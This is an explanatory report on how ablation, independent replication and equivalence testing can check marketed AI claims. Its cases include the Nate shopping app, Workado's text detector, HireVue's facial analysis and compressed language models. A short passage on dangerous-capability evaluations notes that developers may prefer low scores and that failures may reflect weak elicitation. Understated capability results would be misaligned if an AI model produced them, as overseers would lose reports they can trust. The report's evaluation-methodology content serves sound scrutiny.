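# Do AI Products Do What They Are Sold On? Ablation, Independent Replication and Trust in Dangerous-Capability Reports

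## What can ablation and independent replication show about an AI product?

A marketed capability claim is a seller's public statement to buyers that an artificial intelligence (AI) product, or one feature of it, can do something or does it with a stated accuracy. Examples are claims that a program recognises machine-written text with 98 percent accuracy, or that an app completes an online purchase with no human help. Two methods from scientific research can help check such claims. Ablation means removing or disabling one part or input of a system and measuring how much its performance changes. Independent replication means having a test repeated by people whom the seller neither employs nor directs.

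The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires sellers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim, express or implied, before they advertise it. The law firm Troutman, in *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), counted 13 FTC actions over deceptive claims about AI. Products that don't work can also harm people who didn't buy them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him.

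### Four kinds of claim

*Another AI Post You Bet* (2023), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, relays a few questions that the FTC gave advertisers to ask themselves in 2023. Are you exaggerating what your AI product can do? Are you promising that it does something better than a non-AI product? Does it use AI at all? A product can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

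Suppose a company sells gardeners a phone app that diagnoses tomato plant diseases from a photograph. For an extra fee, gardeners also get a soil probe that sends moisture readings to the app. The company's advertisements make four claims.

| Kind of claim | What the company tells gardeners | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "An AI makes every diagnosis" | Inspection of the software, the records and the staff |
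| Accuracy | "Right nine times out of ten" | Replication |
| Contribution | "The probe makes the diagnosis sharper" | Ablation |
| Benefit | "You will lose fewer plants" | Controlled trial |

An existence claim can be false even when the product seems to work. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had told them that the app used AI to complete purchases on any retail website, apart from some "edge cases". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the true automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. The prosecutors had yet to prove these allegations. If they are right, customers still received what they ordered, so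 test purchases would not have shown whether AI or a person had completed them. An internal dashboard displayed the automation rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told people that the data was a trade secret.

### Repeating the test

Accuracy claims need replication, and what it can show depends heavily on the data used. Replicators can rerun the product on the seller's own test data. For the tomato app, this means using the same photographs and laboratory diagnoses, which would expose a miscount or an invented figure but not whether the company had picked easy photographs. To check that, replicators need pictures of other plants that the app cannot have been trained on. If the score drops, the app may have learned features of the old pictures more than signs of the diseases. An app can do well on both the company's pictures and new ones from a research greenhouse and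 still be of little use in a garden, where people take blurred photographs at dusk of plants with two diseases at once.

The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, involved this kind of gap. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that the underlying model's training or fine-tuning had prepared it to classify only academic writing accurately, whereas Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic text, the model was right about 53 percent of the time. A replication using student essays might well have found high accuracy.

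The 53 percent figure can be read in two ways. The FTC's press release describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, which fits an FTC official's comparison of the detector to a coin toss if about half the test texts were written by humans. But the notice describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text, which would make it a detection rate and leave open how often the detector flags human writing as AI-generated. A detector that catches 53 percent of AI-generated text and almost never flags human writing is mediocre, but much better than a coin toss. Under either reading, the figure is far below 98 percent. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. CyberScoop reported that the company settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, so the figures were never tested in a contested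 hearing.

### Taking a part out

Replication of the tomato app's overall accuracy would tell a gardener nothing about whether the probe is worth the extra fee. Suppose that outside testers have 1,000 diseased plants and that a laboratory has identified the disease in each. The complete app names the right disease for 910 of them. The testers then switch off the probe, leave everything else as it was, and run the app on the same plants. It gets 906 right. The marginal contribution of the probe is the performance of the whole system minus its performance without the probe:

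91.0% − 90.6% = 0.4 percentage points

Without the photographs, the app gets 380 right, so the photographs contribute 53 points. The accuracy claim still stands, but the contribution claim is in doubt. How much doubt depends on what size of gain the testers agreed beforehand to treat as negligible, and on whether 1,000 plants are enough to rule out a larger gain.

Some systems stop working when a part is removed. The app might refuse to start without a moisture reading, in which case the testers learn only that it checks for one. Testers usually avoid this problem by replacing the part with a crude substitute. They could give the app the same average reading for every plant, or readings from somebody else's garden.

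The word "ablation" comes from a Latin word for "carried away", and surgeons used it before engineers did. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens studied what parts of the brain do by cutting them out of living animals. Georges Cuvier presented the findings to the French academy of sciences in 1822, according to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, a modern history of the dispute that followed. An early notice of the experiments, in *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, describes a pigeon whose cerebellum Flourens removed in slices. After the first slice the bird was a little weak and hesitant. By the middle layers it walked like a drunk, and in the end it could not hold a steady position, though it still saw and heard very well. The intact senses matter as much as the lost balance because they show that the damage was specific.

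Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, applied the idea to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. According to Hütten, Hölken and colleagues in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell reasoned that people who build a complicated system often don't know how much each part contributes, even though they designed every part, so removing one is a practical way to find out.

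Hütten and colleagues' own experiments support Newell. They tested DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects in photographs and labels them. In one component at a time, they set randomly chosen weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) to zero, with 100 random draws for each setting. In the self-attention layers of the model's decoder, they could disable half of the weights they targeted with hardly any effect on the boxes, and the labels got slightly better. Doing the same in the attention layers of the encoder, which processes the image first, lowered the measure for boxes by 39 percentage points and the measure for labels by 29. The team had predicted that the decoder's attention would be the most sensitive part and the encoder's the least.

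The effect of removing a part also depends on whether it is removed before or after training. In their own ablation, DETR's developers left out the whole encoder before training, and their score fell by only 3.9 points. They used a different measure, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because a network trained without a part learns to work without it. For somebody deciding whether to pay for the soil probe, the retrained version is the fairer comparison, since the alternative would be an app built to run on photographs alone.

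### What the score stands for

Outsiders can faithfully repeat a bad test and get the same bad number, so replication does not show that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers score language models (the systems behind chatbots). The paper breaks a benchmark down into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. GSM8K has construct validity if that share is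 good evidence of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

It is often hard to say what ablation and independent replication show about an AI product. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 percent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. They also show how such a flaw can arise. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score on one would not predict how it does with larger numbers, where language models have struggled.

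Raji and colleagues describe some tasks as conceptually impossible, such as inferring criminality from a person's face, where no plausible connection exists between the data and what the product claims to predict. Ablation does not guard against this problem, because it measures a marginal contribution as the difference between two scores. If the scores are poor evidence of the ability in question, the difference between them is poor evidence too.

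A claim that a product helps its users goes beyond what any score measures. Raji and colleagues point out that a product can meet every specification its vendor chose and still fail to solve the buyer's problem. A gardener may get the right diagnosis too late, or may not know what to spray. To find out whether the tomato app saves plants, somebody has to run a controlled trial, giving the app to some gardeners at random, leaving the others with whatever they would have used anyway, and counting the surviving plants in both groups. An app can do badly in this trial even if its accuracy claim is true.

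### Who can run the tests

Anyone who can buy the tomato app can photograph plants and count its mistakes, so outsiders can check an accuracy claim on new data without the company's permission. They can also run trials, which cost more but require only customers and time. Rerunning the seller's original test is harder because the seller has to share the data. Inspection and ablation usually require access to the product's internals.

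Outsiders can sometimes run an ablation themselves. A customer can ablate an input by leaving the probe in its box, and can do the same with any feature that the user is free to switch off. Hütten and colleagues could ablate parts of DETR because its trained weights are public. Most commercial products don't give outsiders this access, so many ablation results come from the people who built the system, who have a stake in the outcome. Hütten and colleagues observe that deep learning researchers often run ablation studies to justify a design after the fact, by showing that a new module brings a measurable gain. A company that learned that its probe added 0.4 points would have little reason to publish the result. Published ablations therefore probably overstate how much the typical feature adds, even if every one of them is honest.

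### Reports that a model cannot do something

Developers of the most capable AI models also publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with grave harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, or could automate AI research itself. In documents about a model's risks, they often report that the model cannot do these things, or cannot do them well enough to reach a capability threshold, the level at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold the model back. The maker of the tomato app would like a high score, whereas a developer close to a threshold has reason to prefer a low one. A negative result is also harder to interpret than a positive one, because a single success proves that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Outsiders often depend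 on the developer for access, much as they do with ablation.

In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of AI systems escaping human control extremely premature, arguing that a system has to work before it can work too well. That judgement is now dated because models have become far more capable, but they were right that this kind of danger depends on what a system can do. Most people learn what a system can do from the company that made it.

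How often do advertised AI capabilities fail when outsiders repeat the test, or when someone removes the advertised part? And how much, if at all, should those results affect our trust in a developer's report that its model is not dangerous?

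## When does an ablation show that a feature adds nothing?

A part's marginal contribution is v(all) − v(all without the part), where v is the product's performance with a given set of parts. For the tomato app's soil probe, it was 0.4 percentage points. A result near zero may mean that the part is useless, but it can also mean that another part carries the same information, that the testers had too little data to detect a gain, or that large gains for a few users barely change the average.

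### Two parts that carry the same information

Suppose a company sells software that scores recorded job interviews by analysing what applicants say and how their faces move. Testers judge the scores by R², the share of the variance in later job performance that the scores explain. An R² of 0 means the scores are no better than predicting average performance for everyone, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. A model that uses only language has an R² of 0.1995, one that uses only the face has 0.0400, and one that uses both has 0.2000.

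Without the face, the model therefore explains 0.0005 less, yet the face alone explains 80 times that amount. Both can be true because applicants' words may already supply most of the information in their faces. For example, applicants who speak fluently may also smile more.

A feature can seem to add little because it is correlated with another, a problem that Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) call correlation distortion in *Feature Importance*. If one feature is a perfect copy of another, its marginal contribution is exactly zero, however strongly the outcome depends on it. Testers who remove one part at a time could conclude that each of two copies is useless, even though removing both would ruin the product. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends AI models for a given task, and its features overlap in a similar way. The models' names and written descriptions each help a good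 deal alone, but either adds much less when the other is present.

The Shapley value divides the credit differently. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. To calculate it, add the parts one at a time in every possible order, note how much performance rises when the part in question joins, and take the average. With two parts there are only two orders. The face adds 0.0400 if it comes first and 0.0005 if it comes after language, so its Shapley value is

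(0.0400 + 0.0005) / 2 = 0.02025

The same calculation gives language 0.17975, and the two values sum to the full 0.2000.

| What the company says about face analysis | Relevant number |
|---|---|
| "It makes our predictions more accurate" | 0.0005 (marginal contribution) |
| "Faces carry information about job performance" | 0.0400 (face alone) |
| "It earns a tenth of the credit for our predictions" | 0.02025 (Shapley value) |

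A customer deciding whether to pay for face analysis needs the marginal contribution, because the language analysis will be there anyway. The Shapley value is 40 times larger, and a seller could quote it without lying. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that it means much outside game theory. It averages over versions of the product that nobody would use, and it can be large for a feature that has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with features that do. They prefer a slightly modified version of the leave-one-out measure, which has a clear meaning because it measures how much worse the predictions get when the feature is removed. Percentages for a feature's "contribution", such as those the hiring company HireVue has given for facial analysis, are hard to interpret until the seller says which quantity they are.

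### Switching a part off and training without it

The interview testers fitted a new model for each combination of inputs. Switching off part of a finished product takes less work, but it can give a very different answer. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that labelled 76.7 percent of its test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the input in each photograph with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Removing the input therefore lowered accuracy by about 76 points without retraining, but only about 13 with it. Most of the original classifier's drop seems to have come from being given images unlike any it had seen in training, not from the loss of information.

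More natural substitutes only partly solve this problem. If the tomato testers feed the app soil readings from somebody else's garden, it may receive a photograph of a flooded bed with a dry reading. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that this kind of unrestricted shuffling gives flawed scores because it makes the model extrapolate to combinations it was not trained on.

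Because retraining can recover so much, a large drop in performance when a part is switched off is weak evidence that a buyer needs that part. A tiny drop is better evidence that the buyer doesn't need it, since a version trained without the part should do about as well or better.

Sometimes, though, people want to know what the existing product does. An applicant may ask whether her face affected her score. Retraining can't show this, because it produces a different product, and two products with nearly the same R² can rank applicants differently. Testers need to alter the face data in the tool the employer used and see whether her score changes.

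Redundancy can also make this kind of test misleading. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied models that use 32 frames of a heart ultrasound to estimate what fraction of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, and compared the effect with that of replacing an equally large area somewhere else. When they did this only in the two frames where experts had traced the ventricle, one model's estimates changed no more than they did for the other area, as if the model didn't use the ventricle. When they did it in all 32 frames, the estimates changed twice as much as they did for the other area. In the two-frame test, the model could still get enough information about the ventricle from the other 30 frames.

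In language models, backup components may take over only after others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies which of two people in a sentence was given a drink. Three components contribute most to producing the right name. Removing them lowers the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup components take over. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. The small drop from removing the three main components shows that the model can produce the right name without them, but badly understates their role in how it normally finds the name.

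### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Real figures also come from samples. If the interview company had data on 500 workers, adding a column of random numbers to the model would raise R² on those workers by about 0.0016 on average, three times what the face added.

Researchers usually account for chance with a significance test. They assume that two versions perform equally well and calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. If that would happen less than 5 percent of the time, they call the difference significant. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference large enough to matter or that the test was too small to find one. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz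 and colleagues (2025) examined 599 psychology articles and estimated that, of those discussing a non-significant finding, between 76 and 85 percent misread it as no effect.

A test's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often treat 80 percent as the minimum, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working out the smallest difference that a benchmark could detect before deciding whether to run it. Without such a rule, a company that wants to report "no significant loss" can easily do so by testing on very few tasks.

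An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who says that there is no difference worth caring about. The testers first fix a margin, say 2 percentage points. They then try to reject two hypotheses: that the full version is better by at least 2 points, and that it is worse by at least 2 points. If the data reject both at the 5 percent level, the testers can call the difference negligible. Checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2 amounts to the same thing. (The figure is 90 and not 95 because there is a 5 percent risk of error on each side.)

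Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that a difference can be both significant and negligible, as when a large sample reveals a real but tiny effect. A difference can also be neither significant nor shown to be negligible, in which case the testers have learned very little. To refute a seller's claim that a feature improves a product, they need only show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below the smallest improvement that matters, because a feature that makes the product worse doesn't support the claim either.

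The margin depends on what a gain is worth to the buyer, so statistics can't set it. In the tomato app, a gain of two percentage points means one more correct diagnosis in every 50 plants. The testers should fix the margin in advance, since anyone who has seen the results can pick one that gives the verdict they want.

Suppose that testers give two versions of a program 500 tasks each, using different tasks for each version, and both score 80 percent. The identical scores look like good evidence that the versions are equally good. But the standard error of the difference is

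√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0253

and the 90 percent interval extends 1.645 times that far in each direction, or about 4.2 points. One version could easily be 3 points better than the other, so the testers cannot meet a 2-point margin. Shrinking the interval to 2 points either way takes about 2,165 tasks per version, and even then the scores have to come out level. For an 80 percent chance of passing when the versions really are equally good, Lakens's formula gives about 6,850 tasks per version.

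It is much cheaper to give both versions the same tasks. Suppose they take the same 500 and differ on 30 of them, or 6 percent, with each version getting 15 right that the other gets wrong. How hard the tasks are no longer matters, only how often the versions disagree. The standard error falls to

√(0.06 / 500) = 0.0110

and the interval to about 1.8 points either way, which meets the margin. An 80 percent chance of passing now takes about 1,285 shared tasks.

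The tomato testers tried both versions of the app on the same 1,000 plants. Suppose the app got 12 plants right only with the probe and 8 only without it, which gives the gap of 0.4 points. The 90 percent interval for the probe's contribution then runs from −0.3 to +1.1 points. This is enough to show that the contribution is negligible if the margin is 2 points, but not if it is 1 point.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, so they make the interval too narrow when, for example, five questions are about the same document. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

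### An audit of claims that nothing was lost

Developers often compress language models by storing their weights less precisely or deleting some of them, which makes the models cheaper to run. This is a kind of ablation in which the seller hopes to find no loss of quality, and announcements often call the loss "negligible". In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 claims that a compressed model matches its original. Seven came from research papers, seven from official model pages or company announcements, and three from software vendors' documentation. Before calculating whether any evaluation was large enough, Singh set a fixed protocol with the wording that made a claim eligible, the formulas and a margin of 2 points.

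Singh excluded one claim because the quotation on record did not appear in its source. None of the other 16 sources had declared a margin in advance, and none had released question-by-question results for the benchmarks behind its claim, although three had done so for other benchmarks. Outsiders cannot run the paired test without those results. Singh could not assess five of the claims. One rested on a graded score, and the audit's method works only for answers marked right or wrong. The other four lacked basic information, such as the number of questions or the original model's score.

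Ten of the 11 evaluations that Singh could assess were large enough for a 2-point margin, with 12,410 to 42,701 questions each. The exception, the paper that introduced the well-known compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions, fewer than the 2,010 that Singh's formula required. Singh treats this case as borderline because the requirement depends on how often the compressed and original models disagree. No source had reported that rate, so Singh estimated it from 1,707 public comparisons.

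Singh's formula probably requires too few questions. When two models are equally good, chance can push the measured difference past the margin in either direction, but the formula accounts for only one direction. Equally good models therefore have about a 60 percent chance of passing, instead of the 80 percent Singh intended. Lakens's formula raises every requirement by 39 percent. Ten evaluations still meet it easily, but GPTQ's now falls short even at the favourable end of Singh's range, where it would need about 1,890 questions.

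The audit's findings are mostly encouraging about the size of these evaluations but discouraging about whether anyone can check them. Singh does not call any claim false. Even when an evaluation is large enough, someone still has to run the equivalence test, and the model has to pass it, to show that a claim is true. Many of the evaluations pool several benchmarks, and results on single tasks are much less conclusive. In 309 single-task comparisons of one vendor's compressed models, 17 percent met the 2-point margin, 6 percent showed a significant difference and most of the others showed neither.

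Freezing the protocol did not remove the need for judgement. For ten days Singh reported that four evaluations were too small. That figure treated the largest difference each source reported as the source's margin. Singh withdrew it because a margin must be set beforehand, and these differences were measured results. The frozen text made the mistake easy to see, which is a good reason to freeze a protocol.

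The public comparisons also show that a model's score can stay the same when its answers change. In 145 of them the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. Results can also depend on luck in preparing the model. Singh compared GPTQ with a rival method, using random samples of text to tune the compression, and in five of eight comparisons a different sample could change which method won. The confidence intervals above don't account for this kind of luck. Testers who retrain a product without a feature should therefore do so several times, as Hooker and colleagues did with their image classifiers.

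### Averages that hide some users

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from a speech recognition system and retrained the component that connects its audio and language parts. With two of the 32 audio layers removed, the share of words that the system got wrong rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent for Black speakers, who already had the highest error rate. The overall share fell slightly, from 21.6 to 21.1 percent, and that result alone would suggest that the layers added nothing.

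That rise alone is modest evidence, because the researchers compared seven ethnic groups, trained each version only once, and used a significance test that treats every recording as independent, even if one person made several. But the pattern became much clearer as they removed more layers. With eight removed, the error rate was 51.0 percent for Black speakers and 26.5 percent for Asian speakers, and the gap between the two groups had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points. By then the average had also become much worse, so it also showed the damage. In two smaller systems, the average got worse as soon as the researchers removed the first layers.

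Opposite effects can also cancel out. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They found that a stable overall stereotyping score could hide large opposing shifts for different demographic groups.

The same could be true of the soil probe. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 tomato plants had root rot, which waterlogged soil encourages, and that all 12 of the probe's extra correct diagnoses were among them. The probe would then raise accuracy on root rot by 30 points but lose 8 correct diagnoses among the other 960 plants. A gardener on heavy clay might want to buy it, but one on sand should not. An ablation measures a part's contribution on one mix of cases, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against assuming that the contribution would be the same on another benchmark.

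Testers who search through dozens of groups after the fact will find a pattern like this by luck, so they should name the groups that matter before they start and collect enough data on each one. If the two versions of the app disagree on 6 percent of cases, the testers would need about 1,285 plants with root rot, rather than the 40 they had, for an 80 percent chance of showing that the probe makes less than 2 points' difference to root rot.

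## Do AI hiring tools predict job performance from the signals they advertise?

HireVue sells software that records job interviews by webcam and, if customers want, scores them with AI. It launched the scoring in 2014, and for several years the scores could depend on applicants' facial movements as well as their words and voices. The company later concluded that facial movements added very little to its predictions and stopped using them. HireVue's own figures suggest that its interview scores modestly predict job performance, but neither of the two outside audits it published in 2021 tested this.

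### What HireVue said about the face

Larsen (2018), HireVue's chief technology officer, wrote in *Train, Validate, Re-train* that the company's assessments considered what a human interviewer would notice, including words, meaning and facial movements, and that they included only data points "proven to be predictive of job performance". HireVue said in a July 2018 statement that its approach predicted performance measurably better than human evaluators did.

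Harwell (2019) reported in the Washington Post article *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* that more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, were using HireVue's system, which had analysed more than a million applicants. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, told Harwell that "facial action units", the small movements into which researchers break down facial expressions, could make up 29 percent of a person's score. The applicant's words and tone of voice made up the rest.

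On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate HireVue. EPIC's *In re HireVue* states that, by HireVue's account, 10 to 30 percent of a score came from facial expressions. HireVue said that it did not use facial recognition, meaning that it did not identify people by their faces, but EPIC pointed out that the FTC's definition also covers software that reads expressions. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) also alleged that HireVue had not ensured that its assessments were accurate, reliable or valid. EPIC could not easily test them because HireVue had declined to open the system to an independent audit. Bloomberg Law reported that the FTC confirmed receiving the complaint but declined to comment further.

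HireVue (2021) announced on 12 January that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020. It was removing facial features from existing models as each came up for annual review, and *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by ORCAA, a consultancy that audited HireVue, listed this work as still under way in December 2020. Some employers were therefore probably still using scores based partly on faces months after HireVue had decided that visual analysis was unnecessary in new models.

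Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent to a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said that this contribution didn't justify the concerns people had about bias.

### How 29 percent of a score can add almost nothing

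HireVue has described the importance of the face with three different quantities.

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| "A very small percentage" (2018) | The characteristics that the model reviews |
| Up to 29 percent (2019) | An applicant's score |
| 0.25 percent, or 4 percent in customer-facing jobs (2021) | The model's predictive power (for all nonverbal data) |

All three can be true at once. Suppose that a score is 71 percent a rating of the applicant's language and 29 percent a rating of her face. If both ratings are 70, her score is 70 with or without the face. Zuloaga told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely", so many applicants may be in this position. But an applicant with 80 for language and 50 for face gets

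0.71 × 80 + 0.29 × 50 = 71.3

and loses almost nine points. If people like her do just as well in the job as their words suggested, the face has changed who gets hired without making the predictions any better.

The same thing can happen across a whole pool of applicants. Suppose that the language rating has a correlation of 0.40 with later job performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The face rating has a correlation of 0.20 with performance and 0.50 with the language rating. If both ratings are equally spread out, the correlation between the combined score and performance is

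(0.71 × 0.40 + 0.29 × 0.20) / √(0.71² + 0.29² + 2 × 0.71 × 0.29 × 0.50) = 0.38

The face has a little predictive value on its own, but here it accounts for 29 percent of the score and makes the predictions slightly worse.

With unlimited data, a model would learn to give the face no weight in this example, but real models learn from much less. Mondragon said one interview could yield up to 500,000 data points, and HireVue has built models for particular employers from samples of a few hundred people. With so many inputs and so few people, some facial movements will correlate with good performance by chance. HireVue says it uses standard techniques to limit this problem. One technique it lists, ridge regression, also tends to spread weight across inputs that carry the same information, which could increase the face's share of the score without improving the predictions.

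### How far to trust the 0.25 percent

Zuloaga's figures are the company's own, and Kahn's report gives no sample sizes or margins of error for them. It also doesn't define "predictive power", which matters more for the 4 percent figure than for the 0.25 percent one. The scores from a HireVue model for sales representatives had a correlation of 0.42 with sales performance, so they explained 17.6 percent of the variance. If nonverbal data supplied 4 percent of that, removing it would lower the correlation only to 0.41. If it supplied 4 percentage points, the correlation would fall to 0.37, and an employer might reasonably pay to avoid that. With 0.25 percent, the correlation still rounds to 0.42 on both readings. The ambiguity therefore has little effect on the finding that the face added almost nothing in most jobs, unless the figure divides credit among the inputs, as the Shapley value does,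 instead of measuring a marginal contribution.

*HireVue's Assessment Science*, a white paper from the company (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), lists the "impact" of a few language features in an example model with 13,335 features. Emotion words account for 0.2 percent of the model's performance and pronoun usage for 2 percent. If Zuloaga was using the same measure, all the nonverbal data in a typical model contributed about as much to performance as emotion words did in this one.

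By January 2021, HireVue had a reason to understate what this feature did, because it had already removed it and customers would want to hear that they had lost nothing. Still, the admission was awkward for a company that had said it used only proven predictors. In September 2021, *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology* (Zuloaga, 2021) announced that new models would also stop using tone of voice and pauses, because they were not adding much either. HireVue's *Our Science* now says that its AI scores only the transcript of what a candidate says.

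According to Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, HireVue's language analysis had improved so much that nonverbal data no longer added significant predictive power. This is plausible, but it means that the 0.25 percent describes what facial data contributed alongside the language analysis of about 2020, not what it contributed in 2018, when the company was promoting it. In September 2021 HireVue reported that its power to predict competencies had risen by almost 40 percent on average, after an update that included better transcription and language analysis. But it had dropped facial data from new models well before then. Either earlier advances in language analysis had already made facial data redundant, or facial data had never added much. Ablations of the 2018 models could show which.

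### What the outside auditors examined

O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) is led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for a book criticizing algorithms. It audited HireVue in April and May 2020 and concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". That conclusion does not address whether the assessments predict job performance.

The audit covered only HireVue's ready-made assessments for hiring people early in their careers. These combine recorded answers with short games to score eight competencies, such as adaptability and communication. ORCAA found that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. ORCAA did not compare the software's scores with candidates' later performance at work. The audit also left out HireVue's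 custom assessments, which are designed around outcomes such as sales or performance reviews.

HireVue called the audited assessment "representative" in its announcement, but ORCAA, which had encouraged the company to choose a challenging case, wrote that it was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. ORCAA found, for example, that the software was setting aside a disproportionate number of minority candidates' videos for human review, largely because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue then began scoring these answers automatically, after checking that its training data contained enough of them. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of the status of such fixes.

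HireVue (2021) released a second favourable audit in April, by the psychologist Richard Landers. He interviewed the company's science team, read close to 1,000 pages of documents, and found no weakness that critically undermined its approach. His audit is useful evidence about whether HireVue follows good professional practice, but he reviewed the company's evidence rather than independently replicating it.

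### How well the scores predict performance

The white paper's own results are the most favourable evidence for HireVue. Leutner and colleagues report how closely interview scores matched various outcomes in six jobs.

| Job | Outcome | Initial sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre reservation sales | Sales performance | 404 | 0.25 |
| Retail sales associate | Staying for one year | 696 | 0.29 |
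| Driver | Safety behaviour | 710 | 0.34 |
| Tutor | Client ratings | 6,345 | 0.35 |
| Sales representative | Sales performance | 380 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.49 |

Excluding the flight attendants, the scores explain between 6 and 18 percent of the variance in the outcomes. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a person with an above-average score has a 58 to 64 percent chance of an above-average outcome, compared with 50 percent by chance. That's a weak basis for judging one applicant, but it could be very useful to an employer with thousands of them. HireVue says the figures are comparable to those for structured interviews, which take far more staff time.

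The highest correlation in the table, with "hiring outcomes", is the least informative because the term presumably refers to who got the job, not how well they did it. If recruiters could see the scores when they decided, the result would also be partly circular, since the scores could have influenced their decisions. In 2018 HireVue said that its assessments did not predict the opinions of hiring managers.

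Zuloaga wrote in a September 2021 post that HireVue optimises its assessments to match the ratings of trained human evaluators, and Leutner and colleagues report correlations of 0.55 to 0.74 with such ratings. A program that can imitate a trained evaluator could save an employer a great deal of time, but whether it picks good workers depends on whether the evaluator does.

HireVue chose the six examples, and its white paper doesn't date them, so some of the models may have used faces and voices. The white paper says the competency figures come from people who were not in the models' training data. It doesn't say this about the six job outcomes, although it describes testing on held-out data as HireVue's normal practice. With samples as small as 380, testing a model on its own training data could inflate the results considerably.

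### Personality scores that depend on the file format

Outsiders can test a hiring tool's consistency without data on job performance. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues did this for Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate a job seeker's personality from a résumé or social media profile. Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey among its users, and Crystal claimed that 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies used its products, but neither company distinguished hiring from other uses such as sales.

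The researchers collected profiles from real job applicants and submitted each person's material in different forms. The vendors treat a résumé and a LinkedIn profile as interchangeable, so both should give the same person roughly the same personality. With both products, the two sources gave substantially different results. Crystal also often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

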